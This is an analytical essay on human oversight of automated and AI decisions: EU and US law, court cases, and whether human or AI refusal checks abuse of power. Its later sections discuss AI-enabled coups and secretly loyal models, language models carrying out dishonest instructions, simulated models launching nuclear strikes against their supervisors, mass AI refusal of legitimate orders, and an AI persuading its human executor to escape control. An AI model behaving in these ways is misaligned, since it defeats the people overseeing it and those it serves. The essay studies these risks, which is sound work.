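It is less clear how much reliance is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the result depended on the German court's factual finding about what banks did. The ruling might or might not cover a lender that followed the score in 70% of cases. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that a loan officer relied too much on the score, since a careful officer would usually agree with an accurate one. But OQ needed to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score whether or not the loan officer had been careful, so the court had a good reason not to make her rights depend on the officer's care.

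### Uber and Ola drivers

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom its systems had flagged for suspected fraud. When the drivers asked for information about these decisions, Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases, so the decisions weren't solely automated. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this argument in 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023.

The appeal court treated the reviews as only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, suggests this was because Uber gave no concrete examples of its risk team contacting a driver and then using the conversation to decide whether to close the account. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four drivers won on their requests for information, but the court found too little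 evidence that Uber had wrongly refused the fourth.

The court ruled on a similar case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. Ola's drivers wanted to know about its "fraud probability score", their earnings profiles and how it allocated rides. In the two cases, the court found that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud could all be automated decisions. Both rulings came eight months before the SCHUFA judgment.

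In practice, a company has to be able to prove that its reviewers actually review the decisions they approve. A log showing that an employee clicked a button won't be enough if the company can't show what she looked at, what training she had, or whether she ever disagreed with the software's output.

### Two people to confirm a face

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts what a company may decide without a human, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in employment, credit and policing. Developers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them.

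Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. An overseer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it, and the article doesn't set a minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the organisation remains free to organise its own staff, and neither article specifically protects an overseer from being replaced.

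Paragraph 5 of Article 14 creates a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. It doesn't cover a phone that checks its owner's face. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page prohibits any action or decision based on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

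Suppose a football club scans 50,000 spectators for people it has banned, and the system wrongly flags one innocent spectator in 1,000. That makes 50 false matches. If a single steward wrongly confirms 20% of them, the club will turn away ten innocent people. If two independent stewards must both confirm a match, the number falls to two. If the second steward is highly dependent on the first, in the sense used in the earlier arithmetic, it falls only to six. The club will also miss more people who really are banned, because both stewards have to recognise them. If each does so 90% of the time independently, about one in five correct matches will fail instead of one in ten.

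The word "separately" matters because two stewards who look at the photographs without knowing each other's answer should be more independent than two who discuss the match first. But the Act's introductory recitals, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allow the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the operator of the system. Under the recitals, it could also be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically, though a log wouldn't show whether either person looked carefully at the face.

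The two-person requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception matters because a wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A football club has no such exception, although the most it can do by itself is keep someone out of a stadium.

Even without the two-person rule, Article 26 would bar police who search recorded footage from relying solely on the system's output for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This raises the same question as Article 22 about how much a single officer has to do before a decision is no longer "solely" the machine's.

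The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for biometric systems and other stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027.

### Doctors and employers in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states require a person to make certain decisions, starting with health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary.

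Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. This person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and use independent medical judgement. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, but they may use software for administrative support and fraud detection.

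These laws mostly require a human to decide where a mistake would hurt the patient. An insurer can let software approve a scan in seconds but needs a doctor to refuse one, so refusals cost the insurer more. The laws don't protect everyone, because federal law governs the health plans that large employers fund themselves, and state insurance rules generally don't apply to those plans.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more laws of this kind. One stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The other, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from 1 July 2027 from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers.

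An employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that the reviewer may use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result.

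Requiring corroboration is stricter than requiring approval, because the reviewer needs a reason to agree with the software. But she can find that reason in the same data the software used. If a warehouse's sensors record an employee as absent when he was working behind a pillar, the raw data and the software's score will both show him as absent. The reviewer is unlikely to find the mistake unless she talks to his supervisor, which the law does not require.

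The Act doesn't define "primarily" either, so employers will be tempted to describe the software as one factor among several. Regulations from California's privacy agency are more specific about human involvement. From January 2027, businesses must comply with them when they use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including those about jobs and loans. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

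Newsom had vetoed a broader version of the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools and thought the privacy regulations already covered part of the problem. *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (National Law Review) says the vetoed bill would have applied to hiring, promotion and job assignments, and to independent contractors as well as employees. The version he signed excludes contractors. Most ride-hailing drivers in California are contractors, so the new law would probably not have helped the drivers who won in Amsterdam.

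### Does the president have to hold the pen?

All these rules address the risk that a human signature hides a machine's decision. The autopen is a device that copies a person's signature with a real pen, and American presidents have used it for decades. The dispute over it is about whether a human made the decisions that the machine signed.

In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to put the president's signature on it, for example with an autopen, but may not delegate the decision to sign. Barack Obama relied on this opinion in 2011, when he was in France and had a bill signed in Washington minutes before the law it extended was due to expire.

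In June 2025, Donald Trump ordered an investigation into whether aides had used the autopen to exercise Joe Biden's powers without his knowledge. That November he declared that documents Biden had signed by autopen no longer had any effect. Biden said he had made the decisions himself.

The argument makes little practical difference for executive orders, because a president can revoke his predecessor's orders anyway. He can't revoke a valid pardon. But the Constitution doesn't require a president to sign pardons by hand, and a federal appeals court said in 2024 that clemency doesn't even have to be in writing. Someone trying to overturn one of Biden's pardons would therefore need to show that he hadn't decided to grant it, not just that he hadn't signed it himself.

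Biden's grants of clemency to large groups are the harder cases. He told the *New York Times* that he had approved the criteria, and his staff then worked out who met them. If choosing the criteria counts as deciding, a president could presumably let software apply them to thousands of names. The 2005 opinion dealt with a president signing a bill, so it doesn't settle how specific a president's decision about a group has to be.

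Under the opinion, a president must make the decision but can have somebody else physically sign the document. Mandated human execution of an AI delegate's decision therefore protects only the part that American law considers less important, unless the person must also make a decision of her own.

### Are these laws asking for the impossible?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. People defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and explanations of how it works don't reliably help.

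Green also argues that the policies do harm by making bad systems easier to defend. A government agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm, point to the employee who approves its output, and claim that the public is safe. He would require the agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do their job. The public could review this case before the agency used the system.

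The evidence on approval prompts supports much of this, but saying that people can't oversee these systems is too strong. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, and experts working in their own field seem to do better than online volunteers. Whether people can oversee a system appears to depend heavily on what they see and how much time they have. That is a good reason to test each arrangement, as Green proposes, rather than assume that every one will fail.

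The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is more concerned about what happens to the overseer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator who had little control can absorb the blame for an accident in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 Air France crash. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had become used to automation, suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable instruments. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

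Her argument fits the outcome of a 2018 case well, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who hadn't been watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She neglected her job, but Uber had assigned one person to watch the road for hours in case the software failed.

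The laws on automated decisions mostly do not make the human approver legally liable. A GDPR fine falls on the company, and the No Robo Bosses Act regulates the employer rather than the manager who corroborated a dismissal. But a company that has been fined can still discipline the employee who approved the decision.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept many of these criticisms but don't conclude that the law should give up on human involvement. They think lawmakers wrongly assume that a human and a machine will automatically combine their strengths, when the combination may just as easily have the weaknesses of both, plus new ones from the handover between them. They argue that lawmakers should therefore specify the human's role, then regulate the whole system so that the human can perform it.

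"Humans in the Loop" lists nine possible roles for the person who approves an automated decision, and different roles call for different people. If the approver is there to correct errors, she needs expertise, time and independent information. If she is there to treat the person affected with dignity, she needs to listen and reply, which may be worthwhile even if she rarely changes the result. If she is there to slow the process down, she may not need to be an expert. If she is there to take responsibility, it's fair to give her real control over the decision.

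This is a good answer to Green where a law has some purpose other than catching mistakes. A dismissed worker may still benefit from speaking to a reviewer, even if reviewers miss errors. It is a weaker answer for the AI Act's two-person rule, which exists to stop wrong identifications. Defining the reviewers' role more precisely won't help if two trained people still confuse similar faces, so the evidence Green demands is still necessary. A lawmaker could reasonably adopt both proposals by stating what the human must achieve and then requiring proof that she can achieve it.

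### Enforcement so far

Most of the penalties have come under the GDPR. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give drivers information that the appeal court had told it to disclose. Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million in 2024, partly because its riders lacked safeguards such as human intervention in automated decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining why software had rejected credit card applications.

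In all three cases, the authorities punished a failure that was fairly easy to see from outside, such as a missing explanation. It is much harder to show that a reviewer who has the right job title and keeps a log isn't really thinking about the decisions. The Amsterdam appeal court did reject a claim that human review had been genuine, but only after drivers had been in litigation for years.

California's law on medical necessity has been in force since January 2025 without any widely reported penalty. That could mean insurers are complying, or that patients can't tell how long a doctor spent on their file. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, the state's labor commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors will be able to enforce the No Robo Bosses Act, but not before July 2027. The AI Act's two-person rule does not apply yet.

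Article 22 could change before then. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract, even when a human could have made the same decision. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the changes to Article 22, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026. It can't start negotiating with the European Parliament until Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

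## Do human executors stop a ruler or commander from abusing power?

Human executors sometimes stop abuses of power. Soldiers have defeated coups by refusing to act, but others have obeyed orders to commit massacres. Laws on automated decisions mainly protect people from bad decisions by software. They offer little help if the software works perfectly and the person in charge uses it to do something human subordinates would have refused to do.

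### The argument from many hands

A dictator can't arrest 10,000 opponents by himself. He needs clerks to draw up the lists, police to make the arrests and guards to run the prisons. If enough of them refuse, the arrests don't happen.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which a government's dependence on human security forces restrains it. A government can't treat its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Some restraint remains even in totalitarian states, because they also need people to staff their security forces.

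AI could weaken both restraints by doing the work of soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a state funded by oil revenue, which has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. They add that rulers might welcome the change because AI officials, if the government can control them, won't build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

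*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the argument to a sudden seizure of power. One danger it describes is that a head of state openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. Another is a secret loyalty, where somebody trains a system to appear to serve the state but obey one person during a coup.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that his main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He worries most about China's Communist Party, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies as possible abusers. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to help oversee such weapons.

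The part of the argument about AI soldiers is a forecast, because nobody has yet staged a coup with them. The other part, that human subordinates refuse to do terrible things, can be tested.

### Milgram's volunteers

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter instructed them to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he answered wrongly. The man was working for Milgram and received no shocks. In the standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When the man sat in the same room, 40% did so, and when the volunteer had to force the man's hand onto a metal plate, 30% did.

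Two other variations bear on the argument from many hands. In one, a second person gave the shocks and the volunteer only did a supporting task; 37 of 40 volunteers (92.5%) stayed to the end. In the other, the volunteer worked with two colleagues who were secretly working for Milgram. One refused to go on after 150 volts and the other after 210. Only 4 of 40 volunteers (10%) then continued to 450 volts.

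The first result weakens the argument, because most of the people a dictator needs do supporting work. A clerk who compiles a list of names is further from the victim than Milgram's volunteers were. The second result is more encouraging, because it suggests that refusal can spread.

When an act needs many people, a small change in each person's willingness to obey can decide whether it succeeds. Suppose a coup needs 600 of a garrison's 1,000 soldiers, and each soldier decides independently. The plotters will almost certainly get their 600 if each soldier obeys with probability 0.65, and almost certainly fall short if the probability is 0.55. A few visible refusals could therefore decide the outcome if they made the other soldiers slightly less willing to obey.

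Later researchers have found serious problems with Milgram's experiments. Gina Perry, who studied his archive, found that the experimenter often went off script to press people to continue. Many volunteers also doubted that the shocks were real. In a 2020 reanalysis, Perry and colleagues found that the volunteers who believed in the shocks were more likely to stop. People who know they are doing real harm may therefore refuse more often than Milgram's headline figure suggests.

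The evidence that refusal spreads is also weaker than it looks. Jerry Burger partly repeated Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70% of people were ready to go further, compared with 63% of those who had just watched one other person refuse. The difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps people need to see two others refuse, or perhaps Milgram's result was partly luck.

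The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher question whether Milgram was measuring obedience. They argue that his volunteers continued because they believed in the scientific project, and point out that the bluntest instruction, which told people they had no choice, worked worst. If they are right, a ruler has to convince his subordinates that the cause is good as well as give orders, and propaganda is a serious threat to the human check.

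### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

Nils Köbis and colleagues compared human and AI subordinates in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In one task, people earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. Some of them wrote instructions for an agent that would do the reporting, and the researchers gave these instructions to other people and to several language models.

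The human agents carried out roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the fully dishonest instructions, depending on the task, while the models carried out a clear majority. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat on the task reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The stakes were also tiny, and an agent who refused had no reason to fear prison. But replacing a person with a machine did remove some refusals in this experiment, and Milgram couldn't test that step in the argument.

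Another of their results affects any safeguard that relies on refusal, because neither a person nor a machine can refuse an unlawful order that nobody has put into words. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own rolls. When they could instead set a machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, without having to tell it to lie, only 12% to 16% remained honest. A minister could similarly tell an AI delegate to minimise unrest before an election without mentioning arrests.

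### Orders that people obeyed

In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland with many middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, told his men that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów. He offered to excuse the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at first. The historian Christopher Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the shooting eventually got out of it. The others killed about 1,500 people. The men who dropped out received no serious punishment, so fear of execution can't explain why the rest obeyed.

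Even a general's refusal may not stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He was imprisoned, and other officers led his army in.

Relying on many people to carry out orders worked better as a check on power in South Korea in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The soldiers moved slowly and mostly avoided using force, and within hours 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it attributed that vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

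Most of the soldiers at parliament took their time rather than openly refusing orders, which gave the lawmakers a chance to act. An obedient AI system would have carried out the order at full speed. Requiring a human signature would not necessarily preserve this form of resistance, because signing takes a second and leaves much less opportunity to stall than carrying out an operation that can last all night.

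Famous cases can't show how often subordinates refuse. Historians can study orders that soldiers carried out or rejected, but they usually miss orders that a ruler never gave because he expected a refusal. The record therefore probably understates how much human executors restrain rulers. It does show that a ruler may find enough people willing to kill even when they could refuse fairly safely.

### Building refusal into the AI

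If machines take over the work of soldiers and officials, their developers could train them to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this for government and other high-stakes work. They want the law to require AI agents that are loyal to their principals only within legal limits, and they call agents without such limits "AI henchmen". A henchman would obey the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble, and it wouldn't fear prison as a human official might.

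In one example, a prison warden wants to punish an inmate for being rude to a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note, so the prison pharmacist withholds medicine that the inmate needs to keep his sight. In the United States, the inmate could sue a human warden for damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't legally a person, the state may be immune, and the staff acted in good faith.

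This example also shows how human execution can fail. The pharmacist carried out the harmful act and couldn't refuse because the forged note made it look like ordinary medical care.

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider banning or sharply limiting governments' use of AI agents. They don't rule this out, but they doubt it is the best answer. Citizens would miss out on better public services, and regulators may need AI to supervise private companies' AI. A government might also abandon the ban if its foreign rivals had no such rule.

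Obeying the law is a limited safeguard against a ruler who can change it. A president with a compliant parliament could legalise mass arrests before ordering them. The law may also be unclear when the order arrives. In the Virginia prosecutions, an AI agent would have had to decide in September 2025 whether Lindsey Halligan's appointment was valid. Appeal judges were still considering that question a year later.

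Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company tries to give its models, asks Claude to look beyond current law and think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed. It says Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

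For the most extreme and flagrant power grabs, Anthropic makes this an absolute rule. In other cases, Claude should judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts or voters, and is acting openly. Anthropic wants it to weigh these things even if the law has changed to permit the abuse. In doubtful cases, it should generally raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take more drastic action.

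The company admits that its training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

### Who controls the refuser?

A developer can change an AI model's values by retraining it, but an army doesn't have that kind of control over a soldier's conscience. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help the company seize power illegitimately, and also not to undermine the company's ability to correct Claude. The second instruction makes sense because a model with bad values might otherwise resist every attempt to fix it. But a company that wanted an obedient model could use the same ability to train away the refusal.

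Anthropic says that if thieves steal the model, or a faction inside the company bypasses its official decision-making, Claude should no longer treat them as legitimate. That leaves the risk that people misuse the official process itself. Anthropic says it has internal safeguards against this and hopes to make them easier for outsiders to trust.

Governments can also avoid a model that refuses. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A state could commission a model without these limits or train its own. It could also switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

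### A thousand copies of one conscience

Each soldier in an army of 1,000 makes a separate judgement, but 1,000 copies of one model share their training and will tend to give the same answer to the same request. In the earlier garrison example, the coup almost certainly failed when each soldier had a 55% chance of obeying. If a single model had the same chance of obeying and all its copies behaved alike, the coup would succeed 55% of the time.

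If a model refuses, the ruler may also be able to try again by rewording the request or splitting it into smaller ones, much as Nixon went from one official to the next. But officials who refuse can resign and tell the newspapers. A model's refusals do the ruler almost no harm unless someone outside his control can see them.

The great advantage of uniformity is that if a model reliably refuses an order, a commander can't find a willing copy. The commander at Józefów could excuse the reluctant men and use the willing ones. Whether this advantage outweighs the danger of uniformity depends on how reliable the refusal is, so the refusal needs testing by people trying hard to break it.

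### When the AI is wrong

An AI system that can refuse a bad order can also refuse a good one. A commander can work around a reluctant minority, but if every copy of the system refused to help defend a city because of the same misunderstanding, he would have no defence. An enemy might cause such a refusal by planting false evidence that the commander was staging a coup. Anthropic recognises that people may deceive Claude to trigger a harmful intervention, and that Claude may repeat a mistake across many conversations.

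Disobedience can also make a system more violent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues of 12 language models, in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Simulations may not predict behavior in a real war, but these results are a reason not to treat disobedience as a safety feature in itself. Letting a system refuse to act is much less dangerous than letting it act without permission.

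Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that rigid obedience can be unsafe too, and that AI teammates should sometimes depart from their instructions. The idea comes from guide dogs, which learn to disobey a command to step into traffic. This works well because the dog can see the car and its owner can't, but an AI system often knows less about the wider situation than the person giving the order.

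People may not welcome such disobedience. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered an AI in a military-style hierarchy that rejected its user's instructions and reported to a superior instead. Twenty participants (71%) judged this to be bad behaviour, often because the AI had acted without permission. Five had mixed views, generally because the AI seemed to be trying to keep people safe. The sample was small. The AI also reported to a superior as well as refusing, so people might be more tolerant of a system that only refused.

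### Combining the two checks

Human executors and AI refusal tend to fail in different situations.

| Situation | Human executors | Refusal built into the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler needs only a few people | Fails if he can choose loyal ones | Can still work |
| Propaganda has won over the staff | Fails | Can still work |
| The ruler controls the model's training | Can still work | Fails |
| The ruler has changed the law | Works if people follow their conscience | Fails if the AI follows only the law |
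| Somebody splits the act into harmless-looking steps | Usually fails | May work if one system can see all the steps |
| The order never mentions the abuse | Works only if people recognise it in time | Works only if the AI recognises it in time |

These differences are a reason to use both humans and AI, but the result depends on whether an abuse requires the cooperation of both or just one. Suppose the human staff would go along with an abuse with probability 0.3 and the AI with probability 0.2, independently. If the act needs both, the ruler succeeds 6% of the time. If he can turn to either one when the other refuses, he succeeds 44% of the time, more often than with either alone. An army that keeps a human force and an AI force, each able to do the whole job, therefore gives its commander a second chance to get an abusive order carried out.

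To get the lower figure, the government would have to make the human step unavoidable and keep the two checks independent. The people involved would need a source of information other than the AI, and someone other than the commander would have to control the model's training. A court or a parliamentary committee could receive a record of every refusal, so the commander couldn't keep rewording an order in private.

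Requiring both checks would also block more legitimate orders, and the delay could be disastrous during a missile attack. The requirement makes more sense for force and surveillance directed at a country's own people. A government can usually wait a few hours before it arrests its opponents or sends troops into parliament, and those are the orders a would-be dictator most needs obeyed.

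## Should an AI delegate be barred from carrying out its own decisions?

When a ruler depends on people to carry out orders, those people can refuse. The same dependence might restrain an AI delegate that makes mistaken decisions or pursues aims nobody gave it. A delegate that cannot move money or unlock a cell has to get a person to do it, and that person can say no. There are serious objections to requiring people to carry out everything a delegate decides, but they are much weaker against a rule that covers only a few kinds of act.

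### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides advanced AI systems into several types, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the book. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts by itself, possibly pursuing long-term goals. The manufacturer could ask an oracle which supplier is cheapest, tell a genie to switch to that supplier, or leave a sovereign to run its purchasing for years.

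An AI delegate with real authority is a small-scale version of what Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own to pursue broad goals. He suggests that a sovereign, or a genie, which carries out commands, could describe what it will do before doing it. An approval step adds a veto to this preview. Mandated human execution goes further because the delegate can only produce instructions, much as an oracle can only answer questions.

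A manager who asks an oracle for advice hasn't promised to follow it, though, while the executor who reads those instructions works for an organisation that has already handed the decision to the AI. Her employer will expect her to comply unless she has a good reason not to.

In practice, people may follow an oracle's advice so consistently that it has roughly the same effect as a sovereign, only more slowly. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that so many drivers follow the routes from navigation apps that the apps change the traffic.

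Bostrom also doubts that oracles are clearly the safest type, because one that works perfectly still gives great power to whoever is allowed to ask the questions. According to the reading guide, a preview has to leave out almost everything about a complicated future, so it helps only if the AI knows which details might bother people. An AI that is confidently wrong about what people value won't know which details to mention.

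### The case for advice without action

Karnofsky (2012), who was then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for AI that advises without acting. He described a program as having two steps: it calculates which action would best achieve a goal, given its data, and then either displays the result or carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought developers could separate these steps in nearly all software and leave out the instructions to act. He called software without those instructions a tool, as opposed to an agent, and argued that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone.

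He didn't want people to check everything forever. For data collection, he suggested letting a system skip particular human reviews once the steps being reviewed clearly worked as intended.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed getting the benefits of very capable AI from many services with bounded tasks instead of one all-purpose agent. Drexler argued that people could guide and monitor AI research from outside its fast inner loop without slowing it much, although he thought applications that act on the world raised different concerns. He also saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps the main idea of steering very capable AI through structured workflows without autonomous agents.

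An adviser's incentive to manipulate people depends on what its developers reward. Suppose an AI system can offer the manufacturer a plan that would save $10 million, which the managers have a 50% chance of accepting, or a more attractive plan that would save $6 million, which they have a 95% chance of accepting. On average, the first saves $5 million and the second saves $5.7 million. If the developers reward actual savings, the system will learn to offer the second plan. If they reward the savings a plan would produce once accepted, the system will offer the first, and it gains nothing by making its advice more appealing. Drexler makes this distinction but admits that competition may still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages".

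*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't produce a docile tool just by wanting one, because systems tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. This is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's tool than to mandated human execution, which doesn't require a docile system. The bank, for example, withholds its login from the delegate whatever the delegate's aims are.

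Recent designs for AI agents tend to require something weaker than human execution. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the Chinese technology company Tencent, would make an agent declare in advance everything it needs for a task. A person would have to confirm high-risk steps, such as transferring funds or sending emails, but software would then carry them out. The software would also hold the passwords, so the agent could never copy them. This gives some of the protection of human execution, because the agent lacks the means to act alone, but the person would only approve the steps.

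### Will systems that act win anyway?

In the best-known reply to Karnofsky, Branwen argues that agents will beat tools in the market because people want things done, and advice is a poor substitute. A driver, for example, would rather be taken to her destination than given excellent directions to it.

The human step also slows the process by a larger factor as the AI improves. Suppose a delegate takes three minutes to prepare a payment and an executor takes three minutes to check and send it. If the delegate becomes a hundred times faster, the whole process takes 3.03 minutes instead of six, which is only about twice as fast. Removing the executor would then make it about a hundred times faster again.

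People may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as simple as clicking the wrong square.

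The market has largely moved as Branwen predicted. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, report that companies deployed many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. In early 2026 the agent software OpenClaw and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. But Bengio and colleagues also report that doubts about agents' reliability and security are holding back adoption, so buyers want autonomy only if the agents are reliable and secure enough.

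The law can limit even a popular product. Airlines compete fiercely, but they all put two pilots in a large passenger jet because regulators require it. A rule that binds every competitor removes most of the advantage of dropping the human, and Branwen accepts that regulation may slow the spread of agents. Similarly, Karnofsky thought the remedy for people who might build agents in a race for power was security measures that stop anyone from launching an unsafe agent.

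This answer is much weaker for rival armies, which have no common regulator. Branwen saw signs that a pilot shortage and operational pressure in the American drone programme were pushing human operators towards approving decisions without scrutiny.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to study and how long to think about a problem. It can also match any tool by only answering questions. Even if this is right, it has little bearing on mandated human execution, because a delegate can search documents and run simulations without a bank login. The rule would slow its learning only where it has to experiment on the world, for example by placing trial orders with ten suppliers to see which delivers on time.

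### Thirty thousand agents

Suppose a government runs 30,000 agents, each of which takes one consequential action an hour, and an executor needs three minutes to review an action. Reviewing every action would take 90,000 minutes of work each hour, enough to occupy 1,500 people at all times. Because the agents run around the clock, the government would need about 6,300 employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays.

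If it had only 50 people on duty at a time, each would have six seconds per action. That is longer than Cigna's doctors spent refusing a claim, but too short to read a contract.

Despite these numbers, reviewing a single action costs little. At a salary of $50,000 a year, three minutes of an employee's time costs about $1.20, which is trivial for a $40 million payment but far too much for a box of screws. The volume of actions is a good reason not to review everything, but an organisation that says it can't afford to review its most serious actions is choosing to spend the money on something else.

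Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't eliminate the delay, because each action still takes three minutes longer than it would without a human.

### Persuading the executor

A human who carries out an AI delegate's decisions can refuse to do so, but the delegate may persuade her not to. Bostrom thought an AI confined to a box would eventually get out because "human beings are not secure systems" against a superintelligent persuader, according to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of his book.

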